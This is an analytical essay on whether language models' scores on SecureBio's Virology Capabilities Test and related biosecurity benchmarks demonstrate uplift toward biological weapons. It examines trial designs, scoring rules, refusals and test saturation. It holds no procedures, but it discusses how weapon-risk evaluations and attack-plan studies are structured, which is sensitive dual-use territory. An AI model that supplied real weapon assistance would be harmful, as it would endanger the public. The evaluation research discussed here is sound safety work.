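# Does outscoring virologists on knowledge tests show that AI gives biological uplift?

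## What is biological uplift, and what kinds of evidence bear on it?

Biological uplift is how much access to an AI model improves what a person can do in biology. In security debates, the term mostly refers to harm, meaning how much closer a model could bring someone to making a biological weapon than they would get without it. The question became more pressing in April 2025, when SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The best language model outscored 94% of expert virologists, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Some people took this as a sign that models could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Others replied that answering questions about an experiment is different from doing one.

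### With the model and without it

Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than a similar person does with only the resources they would otherwise use, usually the internet. The 94% figure comes from comparing a model with experts, and no novice took part. A model could outscore every virologist and add nothing for a novice who can't follow its answers or who could have found them with a search engine. A model that scores well below the virologists might still help a novice a great deal, because the novice knows so little to begin with.

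In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers and outside weapons specialists had 527 people without expertise write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had an unreleased model and some had only a search engine, and the specialists graded the plans without knowing which. In the biological part, specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% of cases. Yet the biological plans did not clear the researchers' bar for uplift over what people managed with the search engine. The bar was demanding, so this is weak evidence that the model added nothing. It is decent evidence that a study can find expert-quality output without finding uplift.

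Leading organisations use the word "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. The word also presumes a gain, which a trial may fail to find. For that reason, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such trials, call it a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*.

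A claim of uplift can be checked only if it specifies who gets help, with what task, against what baseline, and how success is measured.

Studies define "novice" differently. Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, half of whom came from biological fields of study. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit students and professionals, whose motives and patience may differ a good deal from an attacker's.

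Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a small laboratory pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). They concluded that uplift is "not well defined" without a threat model, an account of who the attacker is, what they want and what they have to work with. For a poorly equipped person working alone, they write, the measure might be whether that person can finish a procedure at all with limited supplies. For a different attacker, it might be how much of something they can produce.

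The baseline is the performance of the comparison group, and it is getting harder to keep AI out of that group. Search engines now put AI summaries at the top of the page, so Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to use the plain web results instead. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their comparison group still reported occasional AI use. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said the effect of a tool is "always relative to something". Another worried about a "boiling frog" problem. If each new model is tested against a comparison group that already has last year's model, every gain looks small even as the total gain over having no AI keeps growing. Both reference points are valid, the first for measuring the effect of the latest release and the second for measuring the effect of AI as a whole.

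Researchers can measure success by whether people finish, how far they get, how long they take, or what grade an expert gives their plan. Company policies often don't specify a measure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of those policies, marks one developer down for setting its threshold at "material uplift" without giving a figure. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, required a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scoring range, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to revise a plan they had already written.

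### Points, ratios and odds

Even with all of that fixed, the same result can sound large or small depending on whether it is reported as a ratio or a difference. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of novices complete a hard laboratory task with the internet alone and 10% complete it with a model. On an easier task, the model raises the completion rate from 40% to 45%. Both gains are five percentage points, but the first doubles the completion rate and the second increases it by an eighth.

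| | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 5% | 10% | 5 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| Easier task | 40% | 45% | 5 | 1.13 | 1.23 |

Both gains are five percentage points, but the model doubled the success rate on the hard task and multiplied it by only about 1.13 on the easier one. The percentage-point gain is useful for counting added successes, which would be fifty if a thousand people attempted either task. The ratio measures how many times more likely a person is to succeed with the model than without it.

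In statistics, odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 5% success rate is odds of 5/95, or about 0.053, and a 10% rate is odds of 10/90, or about 0.111, so going from 5% to 10% gives an odds ratio of 2.11. For the easier task, going from 40% to 45% changes the odds from 40/60 to 45/55, an odds ratio of 1.23. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the success rates when success is rare, but the two diverge as success becomes more common. A rise from 40% to 80% doubles the success rate but gives an odds ratio of 6. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, warns that reading an odds ratio as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the effect, and says this mistake is quite common in published reports.

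Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. The body of the paper gives an odds-ratio interval for that number, but the underlying accuracies are about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, a ratio of roughly 3.4. That is still a large effect, but multiplying the baseline by 4.16 overstates the accuracy with AI.

Ratios are also hard to interpret when the comparison group does very well or very badly. If two thirds of the comparison group succeed, no model can raise the success rate by more than a factor of 1.5, since the rate cannot exceed 100%. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is undefined, because it would require dividing by zero. Yet the security debate centers on novices who could never have succeeded alone. It is therefore better to look at the two raw percentages first.

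### Whose help, and with what

How much AI helps novices and how much it helps trained people are separate quantities, and evidence about one is a poor guide to the other. A trained biologist has a higher baseline, which leaves less room to improve on routine work, but can also ask a model a precise question and notice when the answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices' lack of these skills is one reason they may get less out of a model than its test scores would imply. SecureBio guesses in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that the first people to commit an AI-assisted attack will be those who could almost have done it already and got a little extra help. If so, a trial that finds no benefit for novices has tested the wrong group. The novice question still matters because there are far more novices than biologists, and because company thresholds tend to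 refer to non-experts.

Uplift with known agents also differs from uplift with new ones. With a known agent, the model helps someone reproduce something that scientists have already described. With a new agent, it would have to help with design, where there is no published result to copy and a novice would struggle to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The main trials concern known agents. Hong and colleagues chose laboratory tasks that model building a virus from a genetic sequence already on record, and Gupta and colleagues assigned each participant an agent. Measuring uplift with new agents would need a different study, probably with trained participants.

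Making a biological weapon takes more than a successful experiment. The biological plans in Gupta and colleagues' study had to cover acquiring resources, producing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it, while keeping the attacker safe and getting past defences. Troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed, is mainly a part of production, and it helps someone who has already got far enough to run the experiment. Because the stages come in sequence, the value of a gain at one depends on the chance of completing the others. In another invented example, someone has an even chance of completing each of five independent stages, so their chance of completing all five is about 3%. A model that made one stage certain would raise that to about 6%. If they cannot complete one of the stages, their overall chance stays at zero however much the model helps with the others.

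### Three kinds of evidence

A **knowledge test** is a fixed set of questions with an answer key that researchers give to a model and sometimes also to people. SecureBio, which builds such tests and so has a stake in their reputation, says that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Running it on each new model costs a fraction of that. Because each model answers the same questions, researchers can compare models more cheaply than with any other kind of evidence.

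A knowledge test involves no lab work and no novice who might misread an answer or ask the wrong question. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. Scores can also be misleading about the model itself. They will be too high if the answers have leaked into its training data. They will be too low if the testers prompted it carelessly or withheld tools such as web search, in which case a determined user might get more out of it than they did. In its essay, SecureBio argues that tests are still useful for ruling out danger, because a model that does badly after a serious attempt to get its best work probably lacks the knowledge in question. It adds that a mistaken all-clear is far worse than a false alarm, so this use depends heavily on how serious the attempt was.

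In a **text-based trial**, people with and without a model do written or computer work, and researchers compare the results. Unlike a test of the model alone, the trial includes people using it. Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on the most involved tasks, and also collected scores for the models working alone and, on some tests, for experts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers follow a similar practice and publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the uplift ratio and its margin of error.

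These trials take far more labour than a test. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and specialists graded each plan four to six times. The results also depend on how well participants use the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for safety tests, notes that participants often use it less than researchers expect, and may not realise that they can, for example, upload a photograph of their experiment. Training them first brings the trial closer to the worst case, but may take it further from how people behave today. The trials also produce only text. Nobody carried out the plans in Gupta and colleagues' study, and nobody could have been allowed to, so the chance of success that graders assigned to each plan is an expert's guess.

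A **laboratory trial** tests whether an experiment works instead of relying on a guess. It can also measure some of what written work misses, including tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. Hong and colleagues brought 153 novices into a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. SecureBio estimates that a trial large enough to give a clear answer would cost millions of dollars.

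A laboratory trial is still a stand-in for the real work, because its procedures have to be safe for beginners. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so their trial does not cover acquiring either, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. The difficulty of the tasks is also hard to set. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that a task most of the comparison group can finish will hide uplift even where it exists, and they found their own task too easy. If almost nobody finishes a task, there are too few successes to tell a real effect from luck. A null result on one route to a weapon also does not rule out uplift on the others, as an interviewee of Paskov and colleagues stressed.

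Trial results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. Each repeat requires new participants, and SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year, too few to cover every model. SecureBio proposes searching the records of laboratory trials for points where a model helped or failed its users, then finding test questions on which scores correlate with those successes and failures. Such questions could be used to estimate uplift for every later model without a new trial. This would require data from at least a few good laboratory trials, and SecureBio says the link between test scores and potential for harm is still poorly understood.

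## What did the tests of 2024 and 2025 find?

In early 2023, language models scored below human experts on most published biology tests. By the middle of 2025 they scored above the experts, according to Ho and Berg's (2025) review of eight AI developers' biological safety tests, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the later tests, drew the most attention. SecureBio designed it to cover what most earlier tests had missed.

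### The tests of 2024

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) published results for five publicly available models, identified only by colour. Experts had written more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, modelled on an earlier set that people could not easily answer with a search engine. Some covered textbook biology. Others required knowledge from particular research papers or laboratory experience, or covered how to automate and outsource laboratory work. Some were written as a novice would ask them, often with a misconception that the model had to notice, and others as an expert would, with a lot of jargon.

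Models and experts answered in their own words. The experts had doctorates or relevant work experience, could search the web, and took up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts, but one gave incomplete answers clearly more often, and another was slightly weaker overall. Results varied by topic. One model beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches, while models asked to write code for laboratory robots sometimes used functions that don't exist.

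This comparison relied on few human experts. Two answered each textbook question, three answered each question on chemistry or automation, and eleven divided the advanced biology questions among themselves. Another AI model graded the answers. It almost never marked a wrong answer as right, but it often disagreed with human graders about which answers deserved partial credit. AISI described the questions as focused on knowledge retrieval and wanted to test longer planning next. The gap on AISI's open-ended questions has since widened, and by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models exceeded its expert baseline by up to 60%.

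FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, released LAB-Bench in 2024 to test whether a model could usefully assist a biologist. Its multiple-choice questions cover reading figures, working with DNA sequences and planning experiments. The most relevant part here is ProtocolQA, for which FutureHouse put errors into published protocols (written procedures for experiments) and had models find them. In 2024 the models scored well below researchers with doctorates, although the researchers could use tools and the models could not. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 78%, against an average of 79% for experts, as Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reported in AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

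Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make at the bench. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol, which makes it hard to say what skill the score reflects. The multiple-choice format probably raised scores too. When OpenAI researchers turned ProtocolQA into an open-ended test, an expert at the 80th percentile got 54% (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The experts were probably not the same people, but a gap that large suggests that much of the 79% on the multiple-choice version came from having options to choose among. The OpenAI researchers also used 52 questions on protocols that their experts had carried out and that did not appear online. This answers both of Ho and Berg's objections, though the human baseline came from only 12 people.

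The third test of 2024, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), was published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, 1,273 of them on biology, are a stand-in for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers first set out how an attack might proceed, from idea to release, and then had academics and consultants write questions that an attacker might run into on the way. Publishing the most dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the researchers chose questions about knowledge that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

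OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, against 60% for experts, by Hendrycks and Hiscott's figures. Guessing would score 25%. Like SecureBio, Li and colleagues trusted low scores more than high ones. They warned that a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Ho and Berg add that many of the questions read like a science quiz. They suspect this is because Li and colleagues built the test largely to check methods for making models forget dangerous material, and did not prioritize practical laboratory knowledge.

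In early 2025 a sceptic could still object to each of these results, because WMDP tested theoretical knowledge, ProtocolQA used artificial mistakes, and AISI had tested mostly recall. Hendrycks and Hiscott presented the VCT as the test that addressed these objections.

### How SecureBio built the VCT

SecureBio wanted to know how much AI could help with virology, which can be used for vaccine research or misused. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, exam-style questions don't test troubleshooting, a major part of laboratory work. Researchers often have to troubleshoot from an ambiguous image, and they learn much of the tacit knowledge they use in lab meetings and hallway conversations.

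To write the questions, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six years. It found many of them at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. They submitted over 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. Finally, SecureBio removed the questions that people without the expertise could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

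SecureBio says 68 experts contributed to the test. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that 57 virologists helped develop it, and Hendrycks should know, since he directs the Center for AI Safety, which worked on it with SecureBio. Neither account explains the difference. One guess is that the smaller number leaves out people whose questions were rejected in review. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that three dozen people took the test, fewer than wrote it.

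Cai outlines a question in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work. The model reads about an experiment that needs troubleshooting, with the necessary background, and has to decide which factors the researcher should change and which are irrelevant. A baking version might describe a kitchen and a recipe, show a photograph of a flat loaf, and list eight remarks about the yeast, the flour and the oven. In the usual format, the person or model gets credit only for picking all the true remarks and no others. There is also an open-ended format.

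SecureBio excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology from the VCT because they were too basic to be about virology. It also excluded a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test covers standard techniques that laboratories use daily for legitimate research, chosen because they, or something close to them, could also be misused. SecureBio stresses that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se". A high score shows that a model can give good advice on methods that harmful and harmless projects share, but the test excludes the most hazardous steps.

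### The first scores

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to each one's stated specialities. On the whole test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. SecureBio also compared each model with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. Hendrycks and Hiscott put o3 in the 95th percentile.

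The best model available in April 2025 got more than half of the questions wrong, but it outranked nearly all the virologists because they got almost four in five wrong. How much weight the 94% deserves depends partly on whether the virologists scored low because the questions were hard or because of the conditions in which they answered them.

SecureBio was surprised by how low its experts scored. The answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio's explanation is that one person working alone knows only some of what the group knows, whereas a language model has trained on text from the whole field, including papers, patents and online forums. SecureBio compares the model's advantage to "the wisdom of the crowd". If that's right, the VCT measures how well someone can predict what a small panel of specialists would agree on. That skill is useful in an adviser, for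 example to a junior researcher with a puzzling result, but it is less clear how much it helps on problems where the panel would be wrong.

SecureBio found that the first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, fourteen months before the test came out. The lead therefore began before the arrival that autumn of "reasoning" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue on the results, *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, all but one of the frontier models tested beat the experts.

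SecureBio later asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But they all said they did not use language models in their work, so their answers were predictions that did not draw on experience of using the models at work.

### Scores since o3

Scores have kept rising. *Biological weapons development*, on the tracking site TakeOverBench, lists 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had switched off its filter on biological content. The model refused no questions and scored 52.0%, more than any model SecureBio had tested before and about eight points above o3's score a year earlier.

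| | Score on the original VCT | Share of virologists outscored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, in their own areas | 22.1% | – | SecureBio |
| GPT-4o | – | 53% | AI Frontiers |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 67% | AI Frontiers |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o1 | – | 89% | AI Frontiers |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
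| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – | TakeOverBench |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | 100% | SecureBio |

In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, but did not name them. A month earlier, the highest score SecureBio had recorded was 52.0%. The difference could come from newer models or from running the test differently, for example on the text-only questions alone, which don't require the model to interpret a photograph. Until the models and test conditions are known, 52.0% is the safer figure for the full test in spring 2026.

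Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a second version of the test, dated 24 July 2026, with 279 questions instead of 322. The number with images fell from 221 to 172, while the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have written some new questions or reworked some old ones so that they no longer needed a picture. Reflection AI gives no reason for the revision. SecureBio may have wanted to drop or rewrite questions like the few it mentioned in 2025, on which several AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key.

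Reflection AI ran only the 107 text questions, testing its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Beam scored 52%, and the best of the group, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. Beam's score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 52.0%, because GPT-5.5's questions included images. The comparison with people is firmer, since experts averaged 21.1% on the text questions. By late 2026, then, models that their makers can no longer withdraw were scoring more than twice as high as virologists on at least the text part of the test.

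### Routine methods and dangerous pathogens

SecureBio has since built two text-only tests modelled on the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers general laboratory work that the VCT leaves out, with 200 questions on methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) had 100 questions in its July 2026 release, all on practical work with a small number of human viruses that experts picked out as especially open to misuse.

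These tests matter to the uplift question because each covers a need that the VCT does not. A novice would get stuck on routine technique long before reaching the problems that stump a virologist, so the MBCT is closer to the help a beginner would want first. The HPCT is closer to the help that worries security experts most. SecureBio's figures imply that a score of 33% on the MBCT, or 31% on the HPCT, would beat the median expert working in their own area. In April 2026 the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the MBCT and 64.7% on the HPCT, ahead of every expert who had taken either test. Reflection AI's thirteen open-weight models scored between 43.2% and 59.3% on the MBCT and between 48.3% and 61% on the HPCT, so even the lowest scores were above the median expert's.

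Refusals complicate the scores. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and some models decline more questions on tests that cover more dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the MBCT and over 90% of the HPCT. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model can score poorly even when it knows the answers. SecureBio therefore also reports scores on only the questions that a model answered, and on that basis Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on both tests. But neither method measures what Opus 4 knows about the questions it refused, and the fewer than one in ten HPCT questions it answered may not be typical of the rest.

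### Saturation

A test saturates when models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found that this had happened, or nearly happened, to most of the published biology tests that AI companies relied on, including LAB-Bench and WMDP. Of the three most common tests, only the VCT was an exception. Cai, speaking for SecureBio, also described many of the available tests as "pretty much saturated". A company can learn little from running a saturated test on its next model, because a high score can't show that the model is more capable than the last one or rule out dangerous capabilities.

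By April 2026 two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.5, had outscored every virologist who took the VCT, so a better model could not rank any higher against them. The test can still compare models with one another, since the best score SecureBio had recorded was just over half. Percentiles and accuracy can therefore give opposite impressions of the same result. The model with the best score missed 48% of the questions, but a reader who hears "100th percentile" may imagine that it has mastered practical virology.

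A test may fail to tell models apart even when the top scores are well below 100%. On the HPCT, which has 100 questions, Reflection AI's five best models scored between 60% and 61%, a gap of one question. The MBCT has a similar cluster further down, where five of the thirteen models scored within half a point of one another. The models may have similar gaps in their knowledge because they learned from much the same text. Alternatively, some of the questions they miss may have doubtful answers, in which case the highest score a model could deserve is below 100% by an unknown amount.

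One response is to write harder questions. SecureBio's World Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that SecureBio thinks only a handful of experts have. Answers are free-form, and graders check them against lists of what a good answer must and must not include. PhD-level biologists averaged below 14%. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 63.2% on the questions it did not refuse. But fewer people can write harder questions, check the answers and provide a human score. SecureBio raised this problem in 2025, after models began to dispute its answer keys, asking how to measure progress on topics where expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick".

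## Was the comparison with virologists fair?

What it shows that o3 outscored 94% of virologists depends on why the virologists averaged only 22.1%. Either the questions were very hard, or the test conditions and the scoring made good virologists look worse than they are.

### Who took the test, and how

Hendrycks and Hiscott report in AI Frontiers that SecureBio matched the questions to each virologist's declared specialities, and that nobody got a question they had helped to write or review. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, report that the virologists could use any resource they found helpful except AI models and their own colleagues, so they could search the web and read papers.

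In some ways this arrangement favoured the virologists. The models had to answer questions from every part of the test, while each virologist answered only in areas they had chosen. The models also had less help. Zhang and colleagues gave them no worked examples, and Reflection AI, in its later runs, gave them no tools either, so they could not look anything up.

In other ways the comparison made things harder for the virologists. Half an hour is not long for a problem that can hold up a laboratory for weeks. Zhang and colleagues later allowed novices up to an hour and a half on each VCT question. It is hard to say how much the extra time would have helped the virologists. Novices who had only the internet barely improved as time went on, but they also knew less about what to look for. The matching of questions to virologists also relied on their own account of their strengths, and someone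 who knows a technique well may never have used it on the virus or cells in the question.

The word "virologist" also covers a wide range of people. SecureBio's minimum of one year of graduate-level research would have let in a second-year doctoral student, though participants averaged nearly six years. The three biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 by hand for SecureBio in 2026 had 36 years of laboratory experience between them. The Hindustan Times article calls the test-takers "leading experts", which seems generous for a group with that entry requirement. Doctoral students and recent graduates do much of the hands-on work in a laboratory, so they are a reasonable group to ask about failed experiments, but they are a poor substitute for the best virologists in the world.

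Another set of questions produced a much higher human score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions, also from SecureBio, on which the average human score was 40%. Virologists' scores on problems like these therefore depend on the choice of questions and probably on the format. Every model that OpenAI tested on the 350 questions still scored above 40%.

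### All or nothing

Each VCT question has 4 to 10 statements to judge true or false. A test-taker must judge all of them correctly to get any credit, so someone who gets seven out of eight right scores zero on that question.

This rule turns modest differences in judgement into large differences in score. Suppose every question has five statements, and a person's chance of judging one correctly doesn't depend on how they did on the others. Someone with a 74% chance per statement would get all five right about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), which is the virologists' average. At 85% per statement the result is about 44%, which is o3's score. At 55% it is about 5%, close to what Zhang and colleagues found for novices with only the internet. Tossing a coin for each statement would give 3%.

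So a gap of nearly 22 points between o3 and the virologists corresponds to about eleven points per statement. The exact figure depends on the number of statements:

| Statements per question | Virologists, per statement | o3, per statement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 81% | 13 |
| 5 | 74% | 85% | 11 |
| 10 | 86% | 92% | 6 |

These figures are probably too high for both, because I assumed that mistakes on different statements are independent. The statements in a question all concern the same experiment, so a virologist who misreads it is likely to get several of them wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, a person can score 22% on whole questions with a lower accuracy on single statements. Edit distance, the number of statements a person would have to add or remove to reach the correct set, would be a more direct measure. Zhang and colleagues also scored their novices this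 way, and doing the same for the virologists and o3 would show how close their wrong answers were.

The calculation mainly weakens the impression that virologists are bad at troubleshooting their own experiments. A virologist who is marked wrong on four questions in five may still judge about three statements in four correctly, and would be worth consulting. The calculation also weakens the claim that o3 is twice as good as a virologist, since the doubling comes from the scoring rule.

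The strict rule affects the ranking much less. In every row of the table, the virologists make 1.7 to 1.8 times as many mistakes as o3. A more lenient rule would narrow the gap but change the order only for virologists who were already close to o3. The strict rule also has some merit, because a researcher who follows four good suggestions and one bad one can still ruin the experiment.

I'm less sure that the format treats people and models alike. A virologist at the bench doesn't have to judge eight factors at once. They can fix the most likely one, see what happens, and go on from there. Cai points out that the VCT measures only single-turn conversations, so it also leaves out the follow-up questions an experienced person would ask before giving advice.

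Some evidence suggests that question format affects whether models outscore scientists. On OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory work had a median score of 42%. Every model tested scored below that, including o3, the best of them. This comparison dates from August 2025, four months after the news that o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT.

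The two tests differ in more than format. ProtocolQA isn't about virology, and its planted errors may be easier for people to spot than real ones. Even so, the VCT result shows only that o3 was better than experts at sorting true from false remarks about virology experiments, not at troubleshooting in general. Sorting remarks is probably easier than thinking of the true ones unprompted.

### A few virologists' consensus

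SecureBio's answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, so one objection is that the test rewards knowing what virologists tend to say. Laboratories use different methods, and a virologist whose own method works well might lose the point because the panel uses another. A language model has no laboratory of its own and was trained on a great deal of what virologists have written, so it is well placed to predict the majority view.

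SecureBio more or less accepts this description, since it credits the models' lead to "the wisdom of the crowd". Unlike the objector, it considers this useful, because a researcher who asks around the department also wants the consensus.

I think the reply is mostly right for this test. The question writers drew on their own laboratory work, so in many cases they presumably knew what had fixed the problem. Anonymous review makes it harder for one person's habits to be accepted because of their reputation. The VCT also covers standard methods in daily use, so mistakes in the consensus have had many chances to show up. The objection would be much stronger for a test about new viruses or untried methods, where a consensus of three or four people might be little more than a guess.

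It does change how to interpret a low human score, though. The virologists missed 78% of the questions, and some of those misses will be errors while others will be reasonable disagreements with the panel. Telling them apart would require lab experiments, or at least asking the virologists to defend their answers.

The models also consistently disagreed with the panel on a few questions. SecureBio doesn't say exactly how many, or who was right.

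*BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering, includes an audit to find out what such disagreements mean. After 21 models had taken the test, the researchers had experts review 20 of the questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that all the models got right. They reasoned that a question nearly every model misses may simply be hard, but it may also have ambiguous wording, a second answer that an expert could defend, or a mistake in the key. When the reviewers found a problem, the default was to repair the question instead of deleting it.

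These disputes matter little for the comparison with virologists. If the key were wrong on 5% of the VCT's questions (about 16) and o3 had been right on all of them, correcting the key would raise o3's score by about five points. The virologists' scores would also rise if they had disagreed with the panel, and fall if they had agreed with it, but o3 would stay well ahead either way. The disputes do make the VCT less useful for telling very good models apart, because a model that is better than the panel loses points on questions the panel got wrong.

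### Removing what a search engine could answer

SecureBio removed searchable questions, which lowers human scores by design. The virologists had web access during the test, but the questions it would have helped with most were already gone.

Suppose SecureBio had kept 100 searchable questions, and virologists had scored 80% on them and o3 90%. (All three numbers are invented.) The virologists' average would rise from 22% to about 36%, and o3's score from 44% to about 55%. The gap would shrink only from 22 to 19 percentage points, but o3 would have about one and a half times the virologists' score instead of twice. The filter therefore exaggerates the ratio much more than the difference.

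The filter still makes sense, because we would learn little about uplift from questions that anyone can answer with a search engine. But 22.1% is virologists' score on problems that SecureBio chose because looking things up doesn't solve them, so it doesn't measure how much they know about virology.

Some test-makers also remove questions that current models can answer, to keep a test hard for longer. If SecureBio had done that, the models' scores would have been artificially low and the comparison unfair to them. But SecureBio's account of how it built the VCT doesn't describe this step, and Hendrycks and Hiscott don't mention it in AI Frontiers. SecureBio therefore seems to have selected questions only for being hard for people with a search engine, not for being hard for models.

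### One virologist or several

Of the test's conditions, I find the rule against consulting colleagues the hardest to defend as realistic. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account of the test remembers regularly taking failed experiments to several colleagues as a doctoral student, with pictures of the cells and pages from the lab notebook, and writes that this is exactly what the VCT simulates. But in the simulation only the model takes the role of the well-informed colleagues, while the human virologists have to answer without help from theirs.

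A rough calculation suggests that working with colleagues would have helped the virologists a lot. In the earlier five-statement illustration, one virologist judges each statement correctly 74% of the time. If three such virologists vote on each statement and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 83% of the time, and the group gets about 40% of whole questions right, just short of o3's score. Five virologists would get about 54%. Real colleagues share some of their mistakes, which would lower these figures, but they can also talk, and one who has seen the problem before can persuade the rest.

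The only reported comparison with teams fits this fairly well. In May 2026 the Hindustan Times article described the latest models' scores of 55% to 61% as "on a par with the performance of teams of the top human virologists". It does not say how large the teams were, which questions they answered or how long they had, so I wouldn't give it much weight. If it is right, o3's 43.8% in April 2025 was better than almost any single virologist but worse than a good team, and the models took about another year to catch up with teams.

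OpenAI's model card seems to support the same conclusion for ProtocolQA, since it gives a "consensus expert baseline" of 54% against the median expert's 42%. But the OpenAI researchers' paper on open-weight models, published the same month, described 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. If that is correct, the figure is one good scientist's score and doesn't show how well teams perform.

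The team is clearly the better comparison for the claim that AI now knows more practical virology than virologists do, because virologists can consult each other. For the security question, the lone expert is more relevant. Someone trying to make a weapon in secret can't show pictures of their cells around a department, and may not know even one virologist. A model that matches a single decent expert would already give that person advice they could not otherwise get, provided they can use it.

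### What the 94% says

SecureBio compared o3 with each virologist on the same questions and found that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. That comparison is fairer than setting o3's 43.8% on the whole test against their 22.1% on selected parts of it.

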